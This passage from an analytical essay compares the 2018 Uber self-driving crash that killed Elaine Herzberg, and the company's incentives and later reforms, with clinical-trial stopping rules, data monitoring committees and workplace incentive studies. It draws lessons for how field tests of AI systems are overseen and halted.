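Herzberg was crossing from the left, and the car was traveling in the right-hand lane at 44 mph. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
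|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Still looking down |
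| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle directly ahead; can no longer steer around her; begins the one-second pause | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Ends the pause, sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | Disengaged | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

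The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. The car came out of a curve onto straight road 3.9 seconds before the impact, about 243 feet from where it hit her. Full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time.

The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. Both the one-second pause and the limit on how quickly braking could build up kept the car from slowing down much. On a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, without the pause but with the limit, the car would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. After the crash, Uber let the braking build up four times as fast. With that change and no pause, the car would have hit her at a little over 20 mph, which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive.

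The operator missed the intervention rather than suppressing it, because she wasn't watching the road. That night, she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She told investigators she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its records showed she had not touched it.

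The NTSB attributed the operator's long distraction to automation complacency, and criticised Uber for failing to guard against it. Pressure to avoid takeovers can't explain what she did in the last seconds before the crash. If the trial's incentives contributed to Herzberg's death, they did so mainly through decisions about staffing and braking that other people had made months earlier.

### Targets and bonuses

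Uber was struggling to meet its target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, according to company documents that the New York Times obtained and 12 News described. A year before the crash, Uber's cars had driven about 0.67 miles per intervention on one Arizona route and 1.3 on another, BuzzFeed News reported in *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*. Meeting the target required a ten- to twentyfold improvement from those levels.

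Uber could have reached 13 miles per intervention just by eliminating routine takeovers, without making dangerous situations any less common. The leaked figures for March 2017 show one intervention every 0.8 miles but only one "critical" intervention, the kind that avoids an accident, every 196 miles, or about 245 interventions for each critical one.

Uber did not pay its operators according to this measure. The NTSB found that Uber based their bonuses on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, and the operator in the crash had earned one for the last quarter of 2017. A takeover did create a little extra work. The tablet prompted the operator to classify it as critical or not, and she had to report it to her supervisor after pulling over or finishing the route. This work was reasonable, since engineers can't learn from takeovers they don't hear about.

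Other employees had stronger incentives, according to several of Business Insider's sources, who described bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, whether or not the testing had been careful. One former engineer blamed the bonus structure for "everything that drives bad behaviors" in the unit. Uber replied that only a few people had received milestone bonuses and that it had abolished them. But even a few bonuses can do a lot of damage if they go to the people who decide how many operators to put in each car. Business Insider also reported, citing half a dozen employees and internal documents, that the head of the unit, Eric Meyhofer, wanted to show Khosrowshahi impressive figures such as miles driven.

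The best evidence that the measures themselves were a problem comes from Uber. In its November 2018 safety report, quoted by Business Insider, the company said some of the ways it had measured progress before the crash created "perverse incentives". Business Insider linked this to the self-driving unit's reliance on miles driven without human help. Uber's internal audit after the crash also recommended changing how the company measured operators' performance to reward safety.

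Uber's admission is significant because companies rarely criticise their own measures of progress. But it concerns incentives rather than any particular takeover. Neither Uber's statement nor the NTSB's final report identifies an operator who saw a hazard and delayed taking control to improve those measures.

### Robbie Miller's warning

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, emailed Meyhofer and six other executives and lawyers. He warned that the software was dangerous, that operators were poorly trained, and that some kept their jobs after repeated mistakes. According to The Information, which published the email, Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage". The NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents in about 18 months, or roughly two a month, excluding any that happened while a person was driving.

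Miller's complaint about discipline fits the NTSB's finding that Uber kept half of the operators it caught using their phones. He criticized the discouragement of takeovers only later, and he aimed that criticism at the whole industry. *Uber Whistleblower* (The Truth About Cars, 2019) quotes him as saying that companies inflated their miles per disengagement by using absurd definitions, "effectively erasing thousands of safety-related disengages".

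Miller left Uber three days after sending the email. Fortune (2018) reported that his concerns came up in an internal safety review only after Herzberg's death. The crash happened five days after the email. That is little time for a large company to investigate such a warning, but it is enough to stop the cars during the investigation, since Uber grounded its whole fleet the day after the crash.

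He was not the only person to raise concerns. According to Business Insider, a lead safety driver emailed Meyhofer a couple of days before the crash with a list of grievances about the management of the operators. Another employee, who had lost his job some months earlier, told the publication he believed Uber had let him go for raising safety concerns. This is only his own account, but if his colleagues believed it, they would have had a reason to keep quiet about the single-operator policy even if they disagreed with it.

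### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in each car again, and the driver no longer had to take notes. If the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to the driver's supervisor. Drivers could spend no more than four hours per shift in the driver's seat, with a break after two.

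The engineers removed the one-second pause, allowed hard braking even when it could only soften an impact, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. They also changed the software so that it accounted for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks and kept an object's past locations when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash with the new software, the car started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Because Uber ran the test itself and already knew the details of the accident, the result is better evidence that it fixed those particular faults than that the car had become safe in general. Uber told the NTSB that removing the pause had not increased hard braking for false alarms, at least at 25 mph.

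Two changes Uber made after the crash addressed the incentives more directly. The company moved operator training and operational safety into a new safety department, independent of the teams developing and testing the software. Before the crash, the head of operations had also been the safety manager, so the same person was responsible for running the trial and for deciding whether it was too risky to run. Uber also allowed any employee to report a concern and ask for testing to stop.

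Uber had more trouble replacing its measures of progress. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for "Tractable, Credible" Safety Metrics* (2018) notes that Uber called for better metrics in its voluntary safety self-assessment (VSSA) but did not fully develop any of its own. In 2020 Uber published a framework for making its safety case and set up an independent advisory board, according to Transport Topics' *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*. That December it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, years before it expected to finish its new safety management system, so it is unknown how well the reforms would have held up once Uber was again under pressure to show progress.

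### When only the operator is punished

In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The following year, a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

There is a reasonable case for holding the operator responsible. Uber had trained her and prohibited phone use, and she chose to stream a television show. Prosecution also gives other operators more to lose from an accident, which raises *H* and should make them intervene sooner. It probably deters some of them from taking out their phones.

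But a lower intervention threshold helps only if the operator is watching the road. An operator who has driven the same loop 73 times may lose focus even if she fears prison. Fear of prosecution could also make lapses harder to discover. Uber relied partly on operators to report their own and their colleagues' violations, and people are less likely to do so if their reports could become evidence in a criminal case.

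Prosecuting the operator does even less to change the decisions that left her alone in the car. Suppose putting a second operator in every car would cost a company $5 million a year and prevent crashes that do an average of $8 million of harm a year. The company ought to pay for the second operators. But if it bears only $3 million of that harm, and the rest falls on victims and operators, it saves $2 million a year by not hiring them. Imprisoning an operator doesn't change this calculation, but fining the company might.

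After the crash, Uber settled with Herzberg's family, lost its permission to test in Arizona, closed its Tempe operation and kept its cars off public roads for nine months. A company that expected all this would have had a strong reason to keep the second operator. But these consequences came only after Herzberg's death. In the months before, Uber got more miles from the same staff, and the added risk did the company no harm that its managers could see.

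## How clinical trials decide when to stop

Before the crash, Uber's Arizona trial had no group outside the company whose job was to study the results and recommend a halt. Large drug trials often have such a group, because doctors faced the same conflict decades earlier. Suppose six months into a three-year trial, more patients have died on a new heart drug than on a placebo. Stopping the trial may protect the patients still taking the drug. But the difference may be due to chance, in which case the researchers would be abandoning a drug that could save lives.

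If a trial stops early because the drug seems to work, patients on the placebo can get the drug sooner. But doctors learn less about how large the benefit is, how long it lasts and what the side effects are.

### Why repeated looks mislead

Researchers usually judge a difference between two groups by its p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the drug did nothing. By convention, they call a result significant if the p-value is below 5%. So if a drug does nothing and researchers test the results only once, at the end of the trial, they have a 5% chance of a false positive.

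If the researchers also look along the way and stop as soon as the p-value drops below 5%, they are more likely to get a false positive. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the increase in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969). With five equally spaced looks, the chance of a false positive rises to 14%, and with ten it rises to 19%. (Five separate trials would give 23%, but each look at a single trial includes all the data from earlier looks, so the results tend to agree.) Somebody who kept looking forever would be certain to find a significant result eventually.

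A software test manager makes the same mistake if they check every morning whether the new version has beaten the old one and declare success on the first day it has.

### Three stopping boundaries

The remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look, which keeps the chance of a false positive over the whole trial near 5%. Statisticians call the required level a stopping boundary. They often express it as a *z*-value, which is the observed difference divided by its standard error (the typical size of a difference due to chance). A *z*-value of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 5%.

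Three boundaries are in common use. Pocock proposed the first in *Group Sequential Methods in the Design and Analysis of Clinical Trials* (1977), and O'Brien and Fleming the second in *A Multiple Testing Procedure for Clinical Trials* (1979). The third takes its name from Haybittle, who suggested it in 1971, and Peto, whose group recommended a version of it in 1976. For five looks, a trial stops for benefit if the p-value is below these levels (*z*-values in brackets):

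| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 (2.41) | 0.000005 (4.56) | 0.001 (3.29) |
| 2 | 0.016 (2.41) | 0.0013 (3.23) | 0.001 (3.29) |
| 3 | 0.016 (2.41) | 0.0084 (2.63) | 0.001 (3.29) |
| 4 | 0.016 (2.41) | 0.023 (2.28) | 0.001 (3.29) |
| 5 | 0.016 (2.41) | 0.041 (2.04) | 0.05 (1.96) |

Pocock's boundary is the same at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's starts extremely strict and relaxes, following the formula *z* = 2.04 × √(5/*k*) at look *k*. Haybittle and Peto's is the simplest, since it requires overwhelming evidence at every look but the last, which uses the ordinary test. Its overall chance of a false positive can exceed 5%, but not 5.4%, the sum of the significance levels at the five looks.

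For example, suppose the researchers look at the results after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 deaths. If the drug does nothing, each death is equally likely to be in either group, and the standard error of the difference in deaths between the groups is about the square root of the total number of deaths. At the first look, Pocock's boundary stops the trial if at least 16 of the 20 deaths were in the placebo group, and Haybittle and Peto's if at least 18 were. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary requires a difference of just over 20 deaths at every look, so the trial would continue even if all 20 deaths were in the placebo group. At the last look, O'Brien and Fleming's boundary requires a split of at least 61 to 39, while Pocock's requires 63 to 37.

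A trial using Pocock's boundary stops sooner if the drug works very well, but a modest benefit is harder to prove. To keep a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, a trial with five looks at the data has to plan for more patients than a trial with one look: about 21% more under Pocock's boundary and about 3% more under O'Brien and Fleming's. Many researchers prefer O'Brien and Fleming's boundary because it requires fewer extra patients. They also distrust results from the first few months, when a few deaths can change the apparent effect of the drug.

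### Why less evidence is needed to stop for harm

A trial can use different stopping boundaries for benefit and harm. *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains that it is usually appropriate to require less proof of harm than of benefit before stopping. For example, a committee might use O'Brien and Fleming's boundary for benefit and Pocock's for harm. It would then stop the trial after 20 deaths if 16 of them were among patients on the drug.

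Researchers need less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. If they wrongly conclude that a drug works, doctors may give it to many thousands of people for years, whereas if they wrongly conclude that it is harmful, the world loses a drug that nobody had yet shown to be useful. The patients in the trial are also taking the drug now, and they agreed to do so while its effects were uncertain. Once harm is likely, researchers can't reasonably ask them to continue just to confirm it.

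A looser boundary causes more false alarms, and FDA warns that repeated checks for harm can mislead just as repeated checks for benefit can. It also describes an exception, in which a drug seems to be improving the main outcome while a possible side effect is emerging. It may then be right to continue the trial until the side effect can be measured, because doctors will have to weigh it against the benefit.

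Stopping a trial for harm at *z* = 2.41 is the medical version of a low intervention threshold. Such a trial will sometimes stop when the treatment is not harmful, much as a careful safety driver sometimes brakes unnecessarily, and the people who set the boundary accept this beforehand. Nobody later criticizes the committee for stopping on evidence that would not have met the stricter standard for benefit.

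### What a data monitoring committee does

A stopping boundary is of little use if the people who apply it want the trial to continue. In 1967, advisers to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) recommended that a formal committee review a trial's accumulating results. According to the FDA, the advisers reasoned that people closely involved in designing and running a trial could not be fully objective about emerging problems.

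The sponsor, usually a drug company or public agency, appoints the committee and pays its members. Most of them are doctors who specialise in the disease or know how to run trials, and at least one should be a statistician. For trials with unusually high risks, FDA suggests considering a medical ethicist. Apart from their fee, members should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors. People known to have strong views about the treatment are usually unsuitable. These rules can exclude too many qualified people, since the experts who know most about a disease have often worked with the companies that make drugs for it.

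In terms of the earlier model, the rules are meant to keep *K* low. A committee member who recommends stopping does not lose a bonus or disappoint a manager.

The committee sees how many patients in each group have died, fallen ill or improved. The sponsor and the doctors treating the patients generally see at most totals for the whole trial, which don't show which group is doing better. An independent statistician prepares the comparison, and the committee discusses it in a closed session. The sponsor's representatives may attend only the open session, which covers matters such as recruitment and missing data. The FDA treats a comparison as revealing the results even if it labels the groups only as A and B.

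Keeping interim results from the sponsor protects the evidence, because a company that knew its drug was slightly behind might change the main outcome it measures or the type of patient it recruits. It should also protect the committee, because a sponsor that hasn't seen the results would find it hard to dispute them.

The committee usually recommends continuing the trial as planned. It can also recommend changing the dose, excluding high-risk patients, telling participants about a new danger, or pausing or ending the trial. The sponsor makes the final decision.

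A written charter should set out the committee's duties, ideally before the first patient enrols. The FDA also wants the charter to include the criteria for stopping early, though a committee can consider other evidence.

Much of this remains voluntary. US regulations require an independent committee only for emergency research in which some patients can't give consent, such as a trial of a treatment for people who arrive at the hospital unconscious. For other trials, the FDA strongly recommends a committee if participants are at risk of death or serious illness. The 2024 guidance was still a draft in July 2026, and the 2006 version remains in effect until the agency finalizes the new one.

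The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and the drug industry agree common standards, has been quicker. It finished the core of its revised standard for running trials in January 2025 and a second annex, on newer kinds of trial, in June 2026. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) combines the two. The core took effect in the European Union in July 2025, and the annex will follow on 15 January 2027. Under the standard, a sponsor "may consider" setting up a committee, but a committee that could affect patients' safety should have relevant expertise, written procedures, a record of its decisions and a way to manage conflicts of interest.

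Safety monitoring may soon extend beyond clinical trials. In November 2026, NIH proposed requiring a safety monitoring plan proportionate to the risk for all the clinical research it supports, according to CITI Program's *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy*. Almost two-thirds of that research falls outside clinical trials.

### A committee that stopped in time

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Because the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, many doctors believed they would save lives and prescribed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, sponsored by the heart institute at NIH, tested this belief. Some doctors thought it unethical to give patients a placebo.

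The investigators first gave each patient the drugs openly to find one that suppressed the extra beats. When a drug did so, they randomly assigned the patient to continue it or switch to a placebo. The original design tested only for benefit because the investigators considered serious harm unlikely. Before seeing any results, the monitoring board asked for a stricter test of benefit and added a boundary for harm.

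By April 1989, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The board recommended stopping both drugs, and the sponsor did so. The *z*-value for this difference in deaths is about 3.9, which is far beyond Pocock's boundary but would not have crossed O'Brien and Fleming's at the first of five looks. A board that used O'Brien and Fleming's boundary for harm as well as benefit might have continued the trial until more patients had died.

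Nobody treating these patients could have seen the danger, because their heart traces had improved and any deaths looked like the kind doctors expected after a heart attack. Detecting that the drugs were killing people required comparing patients who took them with patients who didn't, and only the board and its statisticians had that comparison.

The investigators followed the patients up, although no inquiry was needed. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991), by Echt, Liebson and colleagues, reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The risk of death was about 2.4 times as high on the drugs, close to the 2.5 the board had seen.

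The trial also shows the risk of relying on convenient measures such as miles per intervention. Extra heartbeats were easy to count and were associated with sudden death, but reducing their number made patients more likely to die.

### The gene therapy trial in which Jesse Gelsinger died

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a rare liver disorder, ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, which lets ammonia build up in the blood. He had a mild form that diet and medicine mostly controlled. In September 1999 he volunteered for a trial at the University of Pennsylvania that used a modified virus to carry a working gene into the liver. He received the highest dose in the trial and died four days later of a massive immune reaction.

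The trial was meant to find a safe dose, so small groups of patients received increasing amounts. The protocol required the researchers to stop if a patient had a toxic reaction above a specified severity. It also set a limit on the ammonia in a patient's blood at the time of treatment.

Investigators from the Food and Drug Administration found that several earlier patients had suffered liver reactions severe enough to require stopping the trial, and that the researchers had neither stopped it nor promptly told the agency. Gelsinger's ammonia level had been above the limit the day before his treatment. The consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving high doses of a similar virus. The researchers knew about the liver reactions and the monkey deaths, but Gelsinger did not when he agreed to take part.

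The US Department of Justice later brought civil claims, alleging that the earlier reactions should have ended the study and that reports to regulators and ethics boards had misrepresented those reactions. In 2005 the university and a children's hospital in Washington together paid a little over $1 million to settle. The three lead researchers accepted restrictions on their work, and neither they nor the institutions admitted wrongdoing.

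The rule existed for just this situation, in which the researchers could argue that the earlier reactions had been temporary changes in blood tests and that the patients had recovered. A researcher who has watched several patients recover will naturally expect the next one to recover too, and a rule can't restrain him if he may reinterpret it after each recovery.

The people who had to apply the rule also had the most to lose from stopping the trial. James Wilson, who led the university's gene therapy institute, had founded a company that helped fund the institute and stood to gain if the technique succeeded. Nobody has shown that money influenced the decision to continue, and ambition and confidence in the treatment could have been enough to explain it.

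### The BIAL trial in Rennes

In January 2016, the French company Biotrial was testing a drug called BIA 10-2474 on healthy volunteers in Rennes for the Portuguese firm BIAL. The drug blocks an enzyme that breaks down some of the body's own cannabis-like substances. Eighty-four people had already taken it, as a single dose or in smaller daily doses, without serious harm. On 6 January, six men began taking 50 milligrams a day, up from 20 milligrams in the previous group, and two others took a placebo.

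On the evening of 10 January, after the fifth dose, one of the six felt ill and went to hospital. The next morning, Biotrial gave the other five their sixth dose. The first man's condition worsened that day, and Biotrial then stopped dosing. He died on 17 January. Four of the other five also went to hospital with neurological symptoms, some severe.

The protocol's main safety checks came between groups, when staff reviewed the results at one dose before giving the next group a higher one. These checks do little to protect volunteers who are already partway through a course. On the morning of 11 January, the staff knew that a man was in hospital but not what was wrong with him, and they appear to have thought that the drug was probably not the cause. The other volunteers didn't know enough to decide for themselves whether to continue.

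In May 2016, the French social affairs inspectorate, IGAS, reported three major failings. Biotrial had not inquired enough about the man's condition before giving the other participants their next dose. It had not informed them well enough for them to reconsider their consent. And Biotrial and BIAL had not told the medicines regulator until 14 January, three days after they stopped the trial. Biotrial disputed these findings and said it had followed the rules. A separate expert committee convened by the regulator criticised the jump from 20 to 50 milligrams and concluded that the doses had gone far beyond what was needed to block the enzyme.

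It is hard to know whether skipping the sixth dose would have spared the other four volunteers, since they had already taken five. But giving it was a poor decision based on what the staff knew at the time. A missed dose would have spoiled some measurements of how the drug builds up in the blood, but a sudden neurological illness in a healthy volunteer was strong evidence by itself that the drug was harmful.

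Suppose the staff were initially 99% confident that the dose was safe. Suppose also that a healthy man has a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an emergency on any day, and that a dangerous dose had a 50% chance of putting at least one of the six men in hospital within five days. If the dose was safe, the chance of an emergency among six men in five days was 30 in 100,000. The illness was therefore about 1,700 times more likely if the dose was dangerous, which raises the probability that it was dangerous from 1% to about 94%. These numbers are invented, but even much more cautious ones would have justified a one-day delay.

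In the heart trial, by contrast, the board had to compare the groups, because heart attack survivors often die and it could learn almost nothing from a single death. The FDA draws the same distinction between rare reactions, where a single case can implicate the drug, and common illnesses, which can be linked to it only by comparing groups. A test car that steers towards a cyclist on an otherwise empty, sunny road is more like the case of the volunteer in Rennes, because one such event is enough to justify stopping.

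### Do trials that stop early exaggerate the benefit?

A boundary controls how often a useless drug appears to work. Trials that stop early still tend to overstate the size of the benefit, because a trial is most likely to cross the boundary early when luck has made a drug look better than it is.

In *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (2010), Bassler, Briel and colleagues compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same questions but had not. The relative risk, meaning the risk with the treatment divided by the risk without it, was on average 0.71 times as high in the trials that stopped early. If a drug cut deaths by 20% in trials that ran to the end (a relative risk of 0.8), it would typically appear to cut them by 43% in trials that stopped early (0.8 × 0.71 = 0.57). The benefit was most exaggerated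 in trials with fewer than 500 deaths or other outcome events.

The statisticians Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes were among the critics who replied that the comparison was unfair. If lucky trials stop early, the trials that continue are the less lucky ones and tend to understate the benefit. Comparing the two groups therefore exaggerates the bias.

A small calculation supports the critics. Suppose a drug prevents 10 deaths per 1,000 patients, and a hundred trials test it, each with about a 90% chance of detecting the benefit. Researchers check each trial's results once before the end, at the halfway point, using O'Brien and Fleming's boundary for two looks. About 31 trials will stop there, with an average of 15 deaths prevented per 1,000 patients. The other 69 will run to the end, with an average of 8.9. Comparing the two groups suggests that early stopping exaggerates the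 benefit by almost 70%, but the average from the stopped trials is 50% above the true benefit. Pooling all hundred trials, weighted by number of patients, gives an average of 10, which matches the true benefit.

Early stopping therefore does little to distort the evidence when every trial is included. But doctors often have only one trial to go on, because after a striking early result it can seem unethical to run another. They should then expect the true benefit to be smaller than that trial reported. Similarly, if a robotaxi company removes its safety drivers in the first week that its figures reach the target, those figures probably overstate how well its cars perform.

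### Leaving the treatment without leaving the trial

A data monitoring committee decides whether to stop the whole trial. A patient's own doctor can take that patient off the drug at any time, which is closer to what a safety driver does. Researchers can allow this without losing the patient's data.

In intention-to-treat analysis, researchers count all patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever treatment they actually took. If a woman assigned to the drug stops after a month because of nausea and dies a year later, her death counts in the drug group. A patient who stops treatment can still come to follow-up visits, so researchers can record her outcome. They lose it only if she also refuses further contact, and they still keep the data they recorded before that.

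Trials count a death against a drug even if the patient had stopped taking it, because patients who stop differ from those who continue. The Coronary Drug Project, a large American heart trial, showed this in 1980. Among the men given clofibrate, a drug that lowers cholesterol, 15% of those who took most of their capsules died within five years, compared with 25% of those who often skipped them. The gap was similar in the placebo group, at 15% and 28%, so the drug made almost no difference. The men who took their capsules faithfully were healthier or more careful in other ways. If researchers drop patients who stop treatment, they commit the same error, informative censoring, that makes a test car look safer than it is.

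If half of the patients in the drug group stop taking the drug, an intention-to-treat comparison no longer shows much about its effect on those who do take it. This can hide harm as well as benefit. In 2019, ICH therefore adopted a framework under which researchers define their estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate, before they choose a method. They have to specify the patients, the treatments, the outcome, how they will summarise the difference, and how they will handle events such as stopping the drug. The framework lists five ways to handle such events, and each corresponds to a question about a test car whose driver sometimes takes over.

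| Strategy | Question about a drug | Question about a test car |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | How do patients fare after starting the drug, whether or not they stop? | How often do the car and driver together crash? |
| Hypothetical | How would they have fared if nobody had stopped? | How often would the car have crashed alone? |
| Composite | How often do patients die or stop the drug? | How often does the car crash or need a takeover? |
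| While on treatment | How do they fare until they stop? | How often does it crash before a takeover? |
| Principal stratum | How does the drug affect those who would never stop? | How safe is it where no driver would take over? |

Intention-to-treat analysis follows the first strategy. For the car, Waymo answered the first question with its 3.3 actual contacts per million miles around Phoenix, and the second with the 7.7 it estimated using simulations. California's old disengagement reports came closest to answering the third.

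The framework doesn't reveal what an intervention prevented. Intention-to-treat analysis avoids the problem by measuring an effect that doesn't depend on the missing outcome. This often suits medicine, because doctors will prescribe the drug to people who are free to stop taking it and want to know how such people fare. A company that plans to sell rides without a driver needs to know what would have happened if no one had intervened, and estimating that requires assumptions.

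Even so, a doctor who withdraws a patient knows that this does not damage the trial's main result. If a car company told its drivers beforehand what it hoped to learn from each set of miles and how it would analyse their takeovers, they would have less reason to think that taking over ruins the data.

### Where the comparison with AI trials fails

Committees are slow and usually meet only every few months. The FDA accepts that a committee may be impractical even in a short drug trial, and suggests planned pauses before each dose increase, or an independent monitor who can act quickly. A committee could not have intervened during the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, but Uber removed the second operator about five months before she died and turned off hard braking about four months before. A committee that met every two months would have had time to object to both changes.

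A committee also needs enough events to compare. The heart trial's board had 78 deaths among 1,455 patients. At the average American rate of traffic deaths, a test fleet would have to drive about 7 billion miles to produce that many. A car company therefore has to use more frequent events, such as minor collisions or near misses, to stand in for deaths, and the heart trial showed that such substitutes can be badly misleading. Most field trials also have no randomly assigned control group. A company can compare its cars with human drivers in the same city, but its cars may drive on different streets and at different times.

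A patient in a drug trial has agreed to the risk and can leave, unlike a cyclist beside a test car. The medical approach is still relevant, because emergency research also includes people who haven't consented, and it is the only kind of trial for which American regulations require an independent committee. If the same principle applied on the roads, a trial that endangers bystanders would need more independent oversight than an ordinary drug trial, but at present it often has less.

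An AI system changes while it is being field tested, and this is the hardest difference from a clinical trial to get around. A drug stays the same chemical throughout its trial. Its sponsor can plan changes to the trial in advance, and ICH's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft released for consultation, recommends how to do so. FDA discourages unplanned changes that knowledge of the interim results may have influenced. But a company that tests a car or an AI agent wants to see the results every day so that it can change the software, which means it can't keep its engineers as unaware of the results as a drug company's staff.

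Each update could also make the old evidence unreliable. Suppose a company with 100 cars updates its software every two weeks. Driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, the cars cover 840,000 miles between updates. At Waymo's reported rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, that gives about half a crash per version. If an update doubled the danger, the company would expect about one crash, but it could easily see none in either case. The company has to combine many versions to get a useful number of crashes, so unlike a drug trial, it has to assume that no update made the car much worse.

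## What studies of other workplaces show about the cost of stopping

Members of a data monitoring committee lose nothing by recommending that a trial stop. Stopping is harder for most people with the power to halt dangerous work. A pilot who abandons a landing delays a planeload of passengers, and an anaesthetist who postpones an operation annoys the surgeon. Researchers have studied workers like these for much longer than they have studied safety drivers, and the evidence helps show whether people hesitate to stop because of consequences like these or for some other reason.

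### Paying for output when care is hard to measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. In one example, a production worker makes goods and also looks after a machine. If the employer pays her for each item, she may neglect the machine. In the main version of the model, the worker finds effort equally burdensome whichever duty she spends it on, so a reward for one duty draws her attention away from the others.

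Suppose an operator divides a ten-hour shift between making parts and maintaining her machine. Each hour of making parts is worth $15 to the factory. The first five hours of maintenance prevent $50, $40, $30, $25 and $20 of damage, and further hours prevent none. The operator takes some pride in her machine, so she would give up $10 to do the first hour of maintenance, and $8, $6, $4 and $2 to do the next four. She stops maintaining the machine once the bonus for an hour of making parts is larger than what she would give up to do another hour of maintenance.

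| Bonus per hour of making parts | Hours of maintenance | Hours of making parts | Value to the factory, before pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | $240 |
| $7 | 2 | 8 | $210 |
| $11 | 0 | 10 | $150 |

The largest bonus doubles the number of parts and costs the factory $90 a shift, plus the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a fixed wage can therefore be the best contract, even when output is easy to measure and the worker would respond to a bonus. They also found that an employer should put easily measured duties in one job and the rest in another. Uber did the opposite in Arizona when it gave one operator both the note-taking and the watching. Its milestone bonuses also rewarded speed, which is much easier to measure than care.

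The management scholar Steven Kerr had made the point informally in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975). One of his examples was universities that hope for good teaching but reward professors for publishing.

Experiments support the theory. Fuhai Hong and colleagues offered some of 126 workers in Chinese factories a bonus for quantity, and inspected what they made. When offered the bonus, workers on a flat wage produced much more, but the quality of their work fell sharply. Workers already on piece rates produced slightly more, with no loss of quality. Ryan Johnson and colleagues found that bus drivers in Santiago, Chile, who were paid per passenger had about 67% more accidents per kilometre than drivers on a fixed wage. Both studies measured behaviour, but the bus drivers were not randomly assigned to their contracts, so part of the difference could come from their routes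 or employers.

A safety driver can be in a worse position than the machine operator. Maintenance reduces the operator's production only by taking up her time, and in a longer shift she could do more of both. But if a company measures miles per intervention, each intervention directly lowers the driver's score, no matter how long the driver works.

### Why pilots land when the rules tell them not to

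Airlines have the best data on people who fail to stop. An approach to a runway is unstable if the aircraft is, for example, too fast, too high or not yet set up for landing when it descends through a certain height, commonly 1,000 feet in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. Most airlines then require the pilots to go around, which means abandoning the landing, climbing away and trying again.

Pilots rarely abandon an unstable approach. In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, their final report to the Flight Safety Foundation, Blajev and Curtis (2017) report that 3.5 to 4% of actual approaches are unstable and that about 3% of those end in a go-around. Out of 1,000 approaches, then, about 40 are unstable and pilots abandon about one of them. AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) still gives a go-around rate of 3 to 5% for unstable approaches,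 and the UK Civil Aviation Authority warns in *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026) that British operators' data show more crews continuing to land.

Most of these landings end well, but the British regulator calculates that continuing an unstable approach makes a mishap 80 to 100 times more likely. The mishap is usually a hard or long landing or a scraped tail. Blajev and Curtis report that 48% of the accidents in which a landing aircraft ran off the runway followed unstable approaches. If 4% of approaches are unstable, such an accident is about 22 times as likely after an unstable approach as after a stable one.

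The contribution of unstable approaches to accidents overall is less certain. The British regulator cites an older Flight Safety Foundation estimate that they were a factor in 66% of approach and landing accidents. Kaya's *Exploring unstable approaches in aviation utilising functional resonance analysis method* cites the airline industry's figure for 2012 to 2016, which is only 16%.

To find out why pilots continue unstable approaches, the Foundation's project surveyed 2,340 pilots around the world. Each described a recent unstable approach and answered questions about it. If a pilot had both landed and gone around after unstable approaches in the previous five years, the project chose at random which kind of event the pilot would describe.

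| | Went around | Landed |
|---|---|---|
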